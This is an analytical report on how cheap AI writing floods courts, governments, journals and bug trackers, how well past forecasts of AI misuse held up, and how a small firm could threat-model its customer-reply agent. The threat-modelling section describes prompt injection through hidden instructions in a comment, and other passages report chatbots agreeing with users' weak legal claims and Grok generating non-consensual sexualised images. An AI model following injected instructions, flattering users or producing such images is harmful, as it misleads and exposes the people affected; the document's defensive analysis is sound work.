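Difficulty deters people from lawful activities as well as crimes. Anyone could object to a planning application, sue a former employer or send a paper to a journal, but few people did, partly because each took hours of careful writing. Many institutions have to read most of what they receive, and they came to depend, without planning to, on that effort to keep the amount manageable.

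### Why cheap writing creates expensive reading

Suppose a submission takes two hours to write and 30 minutes to review. Each hour of writing then creates 15 minutes of review. If a language model cuts the writing time to two minutes, a person can produce 30 submissions in an hour, and these take 15 hours to review. An official who reviews for 30 hours a week can handle 60 submissions, which would take two hours to write with the model instead of 120 without it.

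The increase in submissions depends on how many people had a reason to write but found it too much trouble. It won't necessarily be sixtyfold, because most people don't want to sue anyone, however easy it becomes.

The effort behind a careful letter also used to suggest that an applicant was serious. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects evidence on 50 kinds of communication, including a Yale study of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51 per cent. But the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51 per cent, and employers relied more on past work. This probably hurts newcomers, who have little past work to show.

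### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts have unusually good data because they record whether each party has a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people represented themselves in about 11 per cent of civil cases from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases. By fiscal year 2025, the share had risen to 16.8 per cent, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

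By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries (including motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from additional cases, but entries per case also rose 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations, economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. Hardship fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, but cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly, while those in which only the plaintiff lacked one nearly doubled. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) also found that the self-represented share in 89 districts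 stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022, a period that includes the Great Recession. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the rise had begun by 2024. AI is probably the main cause, although nobody knows how many of these cases would have gone ahead without it.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others that people wrote without a court template. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports the last two rows of the results.

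| Outcome | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39% |
| Plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes two barriers to filing a lawsuit, because drafting is no longer hard and a chatbot tends to agree with a user whose case a lawyer would have called weak. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish that AI made anyone's case worse. The AI-drafted complaints came more often from first-time plaintiffs, who might have done badly anyway, and careless AI use is probably easier to detect.

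Courts also have to deal with invented precedents. Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. That is few for a national court system, but the count includes only the false citations that somebody noticed.

### Public consultations and services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable sources attributed to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90 per cent of these cases, more numerous in 60 per cent, and both in 50 per cent. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000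 pages.

In Sydney, a go-kart track asked its supporters to back its application to the city council. They sent 3,682 submissions, many written with AI's help. The previous record was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) repeats the operator's boast that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. But the submissions average about 94 words each, and one person reading at an ordinary 230 words a minute would finish them all in 25 hours. The longer estimate makes sense only if staff also have to log, sort and consider each submission. If so, the workload depends more on the number of submissions than on their length.

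Schmitz and colleagues found that ordinary users acting in good faith accounted for most of the surges they studied. A smaller group acted in bad faith for personal gain, such as people in Brazil who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In a few cases, organised campaigns filed freedom-of-information requests in bulk or challenged the registrations of large numbers of American voters.

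The strain on governments has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but less disruption than earlier mass-comment campaigns had caused. Their method misses any surge that nobody has publicly blamed on AI, and it cannot measure how much of a surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

### Journals and bug reports

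Academic reviewers used to treat clear prose as a rough sign of clear thought. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that this no longer works, and that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers now use language models too. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) cites an estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of reviews at several AI conferences. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a later analysis, which found that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews at one major AI conference. Much of this is overworked academics saving time, but some AI use is malicious. Paper mills, which sell fake research articles, are using AI to produce more of them.

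Overload can be hard to see from outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that overloaded reviewers rarely stop working. They may approve or reject submissions in batches, or judge them by the author's reputation. The institution then seems to be keeping up, but errors get through and unknown authors don't get a fair reading.

Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, face a similar problem with bug reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that about 20 per cent of the security reports curl received were worthless AI text and only about 5 per cent described real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The rewards may have attracted people who hoped to get lucky, but even sincere users can waste a maintainer's time. Armin Ronacher, a developer on the open-source project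 Pi, describes reports in which a real problem is buried under an AI's confident and often wrong guesses about its cause (quoted in Willison, 2026). He would rather have reports "condensed to what the human actually observed".

### Do people who use the same models start to sound alike?

Most chatbot users rely on a handful of models. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that this could narrow the range of arguments in public debate. Post-training rewards answers that people rate as helpful and safe, so a model tends to settle on a few uncontroversial ways of framing a question. If thousands of people separately ask it to explain a housing shortage, many may come away with the same account of the cause. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked, like agreement among fifty fake accounts run by one person, although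 here nobody intends to deceive.

Experiments support parts of this argument. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with a model trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained model made the essays more alike, which suggests that post-training is responsible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which writing with a model that favoured one opinion moved people's stated views towards that opinion.

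These are short-term effects on individual writers, and they don't establish that public debate has narrowed. Personalisation could have the opposite effect, since a chatbot that remembers its users and agrees with them may push their opinions further apart. People could also argue in more similar ways while disagreeing more about conclusions. Some uniformity is useful, such as when it makes official letters easier to understand.

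### Doubt about genuine evidence

When anything might be fake, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although thousands of people had attended.

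In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults learned of a real politician's scandal and then saw the politician's response. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but only when participants had read about the scandal rather than watched a video of it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

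*Flow-by-Flow* argues that reviewers at institutions cannot reliably tell who used AI, so they have to treat every submission as possibly generated. Someone who spent two hours on a letter may therefore get no more credit than someone who spent two minutes.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

The best-known estimates of how much new web text is AI-written date from 2025 and come from two search-marketing companies. Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, examined 65,000 English-language articles and found that AI had written about half of the new ones since late 2024. Ahrefs analysed 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI text on 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. The figures differ mainly because Graphite counted an article as AI-written if more than half of its text appeared to be. Both companies relied on detection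 software, which makes mistakes, so "about half" is a rough estimate. Graphite also found that humans had written 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results, so people read much less AI text than these shares suggest.

Future models will train partly on generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original human text greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that models did not collapse when generated text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. This second set-up is closer to the web, where old pages mostly remain. Developers can also filter their training data.

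Collapse therefore seems unlikely, though models could still lose some rare knowledge. AI text can also mislead a chatbot much sooner through web search, as happened when ChatGPT got the Georgia congressional district wrong.

### Can developers fix this inside the model?

An early draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), argued that alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, cannot resolve these risks. Their later, more careful draft holds that overload will persist "regardless of alignment quality", because there can be too much to read even when every submission is honest, polite and within the rules. But it treats convergence as a side effect of alignment methods, and says developers could partly reduce it by training models to give more varied answers, with some loss of consistency.

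The argument about overload is largely right. A developer can notice one account that generates thousands of objections, but the go-kart track's supporters could each have asked for a single letter, and refusing to write it would have been absurd. Still, developers can do more than the later draft implies. A chatbot that told users frankly when their legal claim was weak would restore some of the filtering that lawyers provide, and one that wrote two pages instead of forty would save readers time. Neither change would help with a surge of short, well-founded claims.

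Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports a much stronger claim by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who consider the design of AI systems fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions. The evidence on overload does not support a claim this broad, since Schmitz and colleagues found that governments' responses generally appeared to work.

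### Who gets in when writing is cheap

The effort of writing kept out frivolous complaints, but it also unfairly kept out people who wrote poorly in the official language, could not afford a lawyer, or had a disability that made long forms exhausting. Nan Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities over his son's rejection. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer". He has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

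Zhong is also a software engineering manager at Google. Cohen-Sasson found that the rise in lawsuits is not neatly concentrated among the poorest groups. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers still win fewer than 1 per cent of their cases. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, which may mean a few more people are getting something, but dismissals rose by a similar amount.

The case for making text easier to produce is stronger for public benefits, where many people never claim what they are legally entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain complicated procedures that keep claims down, and that many budgets are based on some people not applying. If AI helps those people apply, the extra work and cost come from promises the government had already made.

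The quickest way for institutions to adapt is to make applying harder again, for instance by charging a fee. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. A fee is a poor substitute for the effort of writing, because two hours' work takes two hours whether someone is rich or poor, while $50 is trivial to some people and prohibitive to others. A fee also may not stop the surge. Filing a US federal lawsuit already costs $405, unless a court waives the fee, and self-represented cases still nearly doubled.

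## How well was misuse foreseen in the past?

Researchers and developers predicted many of the abuses described so far, some of them years before ChatGPT existed. Their record is a useful check on today's forecasts, but it is hard to score fairly because few gave a date or a probability, and a warning can look wrong because people took precautions in response.

### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. Only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar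 topics, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months and looked for signs of abuse in the meantime. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe monitoring online communities with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussions, so warning about misuse may have briefly drawn attention to it. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

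Other findings were less reassuring. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model in November 2019. This is the moving baseline problem again, since the difference between the full model and the second-smallest version was more than four times as large.

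Some critics thought OpenAI had raised the alarm carelessly. The digital-rights group EFF argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up was itself risky. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". But they warned that an easy-to-use interface could change this, as the DeepFakes App had done for fake videos, and that nobody could say when. ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later.

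### Forecasts from 2021 to 2023

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to GPT-3, the much stronger successor to GPT-2. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 could write many short messages on one theme with little human help. For harder tasks, such as targeting a particular religious group, it worked best when a skilled person wrote the instructions and chose among the results. The share of survey participants opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people.

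Buchanan and colleagues concluded that no existing system could replace the whole of Russia's Internet Research Agency, as Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reports, but that GPT-3 could help people produce propaganda on a much greater scale. This conclusion has held up well. The survey result is a poorer guide to real campaigns, most of which have struggled to get people to read one message, let alone five. But the researchers' advice to defenders suits that problem, because they recommended going after the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to work out whether a machine had written it.

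Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". False information was already observed, but all four malicious uses were only anticipated: cheaper disinformation, fraud, harmful computer code, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. Investigators have since documented the use of language models for all four.

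Some details were also close. Weidinger and colleagues noted that scammers usually automated the first message and then switched to a person, and suggested that a model might keep the conversation going for longer. Romance-scam gangs now use ChatGPT, but mainly to help staff write, not to replace them. The list was less accurate about public consultations. It described floods of submissions as deliberate attempts to fake a majority, but the recent surges in demand on governments came mostly from ordinary people acting in good faith, which none of the 21 risks covers.

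The list left out models that combine language with images, as well as risks that depended on capabilities several years away. It has still been influential. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, started from the list's categories, partly because other researchers cited the work so often. This influence is evidence that the categories were useful, but not that the predictions were accurate.

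Drawing on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) returned to propaganda in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but unsure exactly how. They thought the changes could include more propagandists, a bigger role for hired firms, one-to-one conversations with chatbots, and messages that read more naturally to foreign audiences. The operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026 include examples of each, such as the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian election platform.

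Goldstein and colleagues were only partly right to expect that language models would make propaganda harder to discover. They reasoned that investigators often caught campaigns by spotting copied text, which a model could avoid by wording every post differently. But operators who use a hosted model also expose their plans and drafts to its developer. The paper listed several unknowns, including when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, although ChatGPT had launched a few weeks before publication.

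### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying it. Many people expected that year's US presidential election to be the "first AI election". According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud.

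Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute) by examining every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from elections around the world. Half of the uses were not deceptive. For the deceptive ones, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI and found that it would have been low. AI therefore added little risk in these cases, because people who wanted to deceive voters already had the means.

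This is good evidence against the most dramatic fears, since an upheaval on that scale would have been hard to overlook, but it doesn't measure how many votes AI changed. The database contains only uses that somebody noticed, and machine-written text is much easier to miss than a strange video. Making one fake cheaply by hand is also different from making thousands of variations. Kapoor and Narayanan were also checking their own prediction, using their own cost estimates.

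Exaggerated warnings can do damage too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and lead to poor policies.

### What is known about the 2026 midterms

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considered the 2026 figure "almost certainly" too low. However, the value of the ads doesn't show how deceptive they were or whether they changed anyone's mind.

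Some of the ads were misleading. One depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that by 26 October NewsGuard had also counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, though NewsGuard did not say that AI had produced them all.

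It is much less clear whether any of this affected the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. The fakes may still have hurt him, because he might have won by more without them. Republicans lost many races after experimenting with AI ads, but they could have lost for other reasons.

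Evidence on the chatbots themselves is better. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, accurately about 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. However, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

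Another fear was that voters would stop believing genuine evidence. Experts raised it before the election in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). One month after the election, it is too early to say whether this happened. Finding out would require surveys of what voters believed, because counts of ads and false claims don't measure belief.

### The Grok images

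In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature that let users edit photographs on X, including pictures of real people, by typing a short request. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these requests. Grok posted many of the results publicly. According to The Decoder, the surge in these images began on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

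The use of Grok to make sexual images of people without their consent was easy to foresee. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 about simple interfaces in the hands of unskilled users, and such images were already an established form of abuse. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites watchdogs who said Grok had brought this abuse from the darker corners of the internet to a mainstream platform. Grok's developer could have tested the obvious requests before letting millions of people edit strangers' photographs.

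The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images, then scaled the results up to the 4.6 million that Grok had made. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. With so few cases, the true number of images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, and classification mistakes would widen that range.

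The non-profit behind the larger figure, 3 million, counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented, as Particle News notes. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which goes beyond the evidence. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate, lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

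X first limited the feature to paying users, on 8 and 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could use it but did not prevent the abuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X imposed tighter restrictions on 14 January, after authorities in several countries had stepped in, but that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs. Restricting a feature also does not remove the images it has already produced, and 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children that the non-profit had identified were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

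### Did forecasters name the right harms?

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | What the forecaster got right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-2 could help people create fake news, impersonate others, fake posts and send spam | February 2019 | No direct misuse found by November 2019, but all four uses appeared with later models | Right about the harms, too worried about this model |
| Solaiman and colleagues: easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse models | November 2019 | ChatGPT in 2022, Grok's image editing in 2025 | Right about the cause, gave no date |
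| Buchanan and colleagues: people working with a model could greatly expand propaganda | May 2021 | Output grew, but most operations reached few people | Right about production, less informative about reach |
| Weidinger and colleagues: disinformation, fraud, harmful code and surveillance | December 2021 | Documented cases of all four by 2026 | Right about the harms, left out images |
| Goldstein and colleagues: more propagandists, hired firms, live chatbots, propaganda that is harder to discover | January 2023 | Examples of the first three, mixed evidence on discovery | Mostly right, did not foresee how much developers would see |
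| World Economic Forum: misinformation, amplified by AI, is the most severe short-term risk | January 2024 | No AI-driven upheaval in the 2024 elections | Probably overstated the immediate danger |
| Kapoor and Narayanan: no misinformation apocalypse | Before the 2024 elections | Half of 78 known uses were not deceptive | Right about 2024, on limited evidence |
| The Fulcrum: AI disinformation could be among the biggest threats to the midterms | October 2026 | Far more AI ads, no measured effect on results | Too early to judge |

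Forecasters named the right harms but expected them too soon with GPT-2, and perhaps with the 2024 elections. The other forecasts don't fit this pattern, and most of them gave no date. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues classed the malicious uses as anticipated, and by late 2024 romance scammers were using ChatGPT daily, which seems a reasonable interval between forecast and use.

Naming the right harms is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. A list of 21 things that may happen is likely to contain several that do, and the word "may" keeps it from being wrong about the rest. The more useful part of a forecast is its explanation of what is holding a harm back, and these explanations have a mixed record. Early forecasts paid most attention to the cost of writing propaganda, but finding an audience turned out to be the greater obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues were closer when they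 identified difficulty of use as the barrier for unskilled people.

Forecasters are also often criticised for worrying about political lies while fraud and sexual abuse grew faster. They did consider fraud: OpenAI included phishing in its 2019 list, and Weidinger and colleagues gave scams their own entry. But Buchanan's and Goldstein's teams, who studied misuse in the most detail, concentrated on political influence. They also worked on text, so sexual images were outside their scope.

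The claim about growth is harder to support because the FBI's figures on AI-related fraud cover only 2025 and the Grok estimates cover only 11 days. Only AI political ads have figures for both years that show a large increase, and many of those ads may not have been lies.

Evidence suggests that AI-enabled fraud and sexual abuse have done more measurable harm than attempts to sway elections. Victims reported losing $893 million in AI-related complaints in 2025, and Grok alone made millions of sexualised images, while researchers have yet to identify an election that AI changed. The comparison is somewhat skewed towards fraud and sexual abuse, because lost money and published images are much easier to count than a small shift in opinion.

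### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

If a warning persuades people to act and the harm never arrives, an observer sees the same thing as if the warning had been baseless. Suppose a new model is either dangerous or harmless, and both seem equally likely. If it is dangerous, the chance of serious misuse within a year is 60 per cent without precautions and 10 per cent with them. If it is harmless, the chance is 2 per cent either way. Now suppose the year passes quietly. The probability that the model was dangerous after all is:

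*without precautions: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.98) = 29 per cent*

*with precautions: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98) = 48 per cent*

If nobody took precautions, a year without the predicted misuse is fairly good evidence that the warning was a false alarm. The better any precautions worked, the weaker that evidence is. In this case, the precautions leave almost no evidence either way, since the probability of a false alarm has barely moved from 50 per cent.

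The explanation that precautions prevented the predicted misuse could excuse almost any failed prediction, so it needs testing against each case. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the staged release of GPT-2 had given researchers and the public time to adapt, and it may have helped. But anyone could download the full model after November 2019, and two years later Weidinger and colleagues still classed disinformation and fraud from language models as anticipated rather than observed risks. GPT-2 was probably too weak to be worth misusing. In 2024, US intelligence officials published warnings about foreign operations that were experimenting with AI, which may have made some of them less effective. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that the fakes could have been made cheaply without AI, which suggests that precautions against AI were not the main reason the predicted harm didn't occur.

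Some forecasts are impossible to score because they allow for prevention. OODA Loop quotes another CSET conclusion, that AI-powered campaigns are probably inevitable but might not be very disruptive "if societies act now". Either outcome would fit this forecast, because any disruption could be attributed to societies doing too little and a lack of disruption to their doing enough.

The problem also distorts which warnings people remember. The harm from Grok was visible because so little was done to prevent it, whereas a company that tested a similar feature and quietly dropped it would leave no incident to count. A record of past misuse therefore makes warnings look less useful than they are. Forecasters could make their predictions easier to check by giving two probabilities of harm, one if nobody acts and one if a particular precaution is taken. None of the forecasts in the table includes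 both.

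## How can an organisation foresee misuse of its own system?

Forecasters who wrote about language models in general had to guess who would use them and how. A company about to release a product knows what the product does, what it costs and who can sign up, so it can make much more specific predictions. It can record them in a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the system, for what, by what steps, and what the system adds. The work has eight steps:

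1. Describe what the system can do and who can reach it.
2. List possible abusers and their aims.
3. Trace the steps each abuser would have to take.
4. Ask what the system adds over the tools they already have.
5. Estimate the expected harm with the system and without it.
6. Test the system by red teaming and, if possible, with an uplift study.
7. Set conditions for delaying or withdrawing the release.
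8. Monitor how people use the system, and revise the earlier steps.

Suppose a firm with ten employees is about to launch an agent that answers social media comments and reviews for small businesses such as cafés and plumbers. The agent runs on a large developer's model, so the firm is a deployer. The firm expects 10,000 customers in the first year, each paying $20 a month after a free trial. The agent could also write fake reviews, run sockpuppets (accounts that pose as unconnected people) or help scammers.

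### The American guidance

The most detailed public guidance on foreseeing misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sets seven objectives for developers, who should identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how they did all this. Each objective comes with suggested practices and a list of records that would let an outsider check the work.

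The guidance is voluntary and still appears to be a draft. After more than 70 experts commented on the first version, NIST released a second in January 2025 and took comments until that March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists no final version, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives the status as "processing consultation". NIST has since turned out narrower drafts, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in NIST's recent titles.)

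AI 800-1 is mainly for companies that train very large models, and it covers serious threats to public safety, such as weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. It does not cover smaller harms, such as fake reviews of a café, but its reasoning applies to them just as well, and a small firm can use that reasoning without the paperwork.

### What it can do and who can reach it

The description should cover what the system can do, which is usually more than its marketing suggests. The firm would say that its agent "replies to customers", but the agent also searches public posts for chosen words, writes in any major language, remembers earlier conversations, and posts from any account that a user connects. Someone who doesn't own a café could use all of these functions too.

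The list also grows over time. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a developer can make an agent more capable just by adding tools, because each tool comes with a description that the model can read. If the firm adds a tool for sending payment links, a scammer gains a way to collect money, even though the model hasn't changed. The firm therefore needs to repeat this step for every new feature.

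Paying customers, free-trial users, employees and anyone who steals a customer's password can all reach the agent. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Strangers can also manipulate the agent, because it reads what they write. Someone could leave a comment on a café's page with hidden instructions to recommend a fraudulent website. If the agent followed them, the scam would appear under the name of a business that local people trust. This is called prompt injection, and Rescorla notes that nobody knows how to eliminate it completely. NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) classifies attacks on agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which can help teams unsure what to look for.

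### Who would misuse it, and how?

NIST calls each entry in a threat model a threat profile. It recommends tracing the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm, including the tasks for which the model is no help. The firm's three profiles might look like this:

| Misuse | Abuser and aim | Steps needed | What the agent adds | Tools they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | A business owner who wants a higher rating | Obtain accounts, write reviews, get past the review site's filters | Varied text, automatic posting | General chatbots, paid reviewers |
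| Sockpuppets | Someone who wants to discredit a rival | Obtain accounts, make them look established, get real people to notice | Consistent personas that reply at all hours | Posting by hand, scheduling software |
| Scams | A criminal posing as a company's support staff | Find people complaining online, reply first, win their trust, collect money | Finds complaints and replies within seconds | Searching by hand, ready-made bots |

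The agent doesn't help abusers obtain accounts, and it can't collect money. If a lack of convincing accounts is what limits fake reviewers, the agent's fluent writing will help them little. It is more useful for replying to complaints, because a scammer gains an advantage by answering an angry bank customer before the bank does, and the agent can reply quickly.

A common objection to this exercise is that teams imagine abusers like themselves. Engineers tend to think of ingenious technical attacks and may overlook the café owner who asks the agent for 20 five-star reviews during the free trial. They may also misjudge what abusers find expensive. Gressel and colleagues learned from interviews with insiders that romance-scam gangs considered forced labour cheaper than paying for a model, which few product teams would have guessed. The firm could improve its list considerably by spending an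 afternoon with a review-site moderator and a fraud investigator.

Teams can also use incident databases to find kinds of misuse they haven't thought of. The AI Incident Database is a searchable collection of reports of harm, mostly from the news. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers similar cases automatically. These collections are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because reporters are much more likely to write about a faked politician than about a plumber's faked reviews. Their summaries can also contain errors, such as the one about consent in the OECD's entry on the Grok images.

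Few studies have compared ways of finding harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tests a tool that shows people news reports of related incidents while they build an AI application, along with possible uses, affected groups and harms suggested by a language model. After using the tool, the 42 AI prototypers in the user study were better at identifying harms on their own. This is encouraging for a firm that can't afford consultants. But the study didn't check whether the harms people named later occurred, and a longer list may contain more false alarms.

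### Estimating the harm

A list of misuses doesn't tell the firm which to tackle first. For that it needs at least a rough estimate of each one:

*expected harm = number of abusers × attempts by each × chance of success × harm per success*

The firm should make the calculation twice, once with the agent available and once without it. The difference is the marginal risk. The figures below are guesses for the first year, in the order of the formula:

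| Misuse | With the agent | Without the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 100 × 200 × 0.3 × $10 = $60,000 | 60 × 50 × 0.4 × $10 = $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Sockpuppets | 10 × 4 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $20,000 | 5 × 2 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Scams | 20 × 5,000 × 0.0005 × $2,000 = $100,000 | 20 × 2,000 × 0.0005 × $2,000 = $40,000 | $60,000 |

The "without" column covers the same people using other tools. All 20 scammers would run scams anyway, so the agent only lets each of them contact more people. But 40 of the 100 people posting fake reviews wouldn't post any without it. The firm also assumes that the site would remove a larger share of the fake reviews posted with the agent, because bulk posting is easier to detect.

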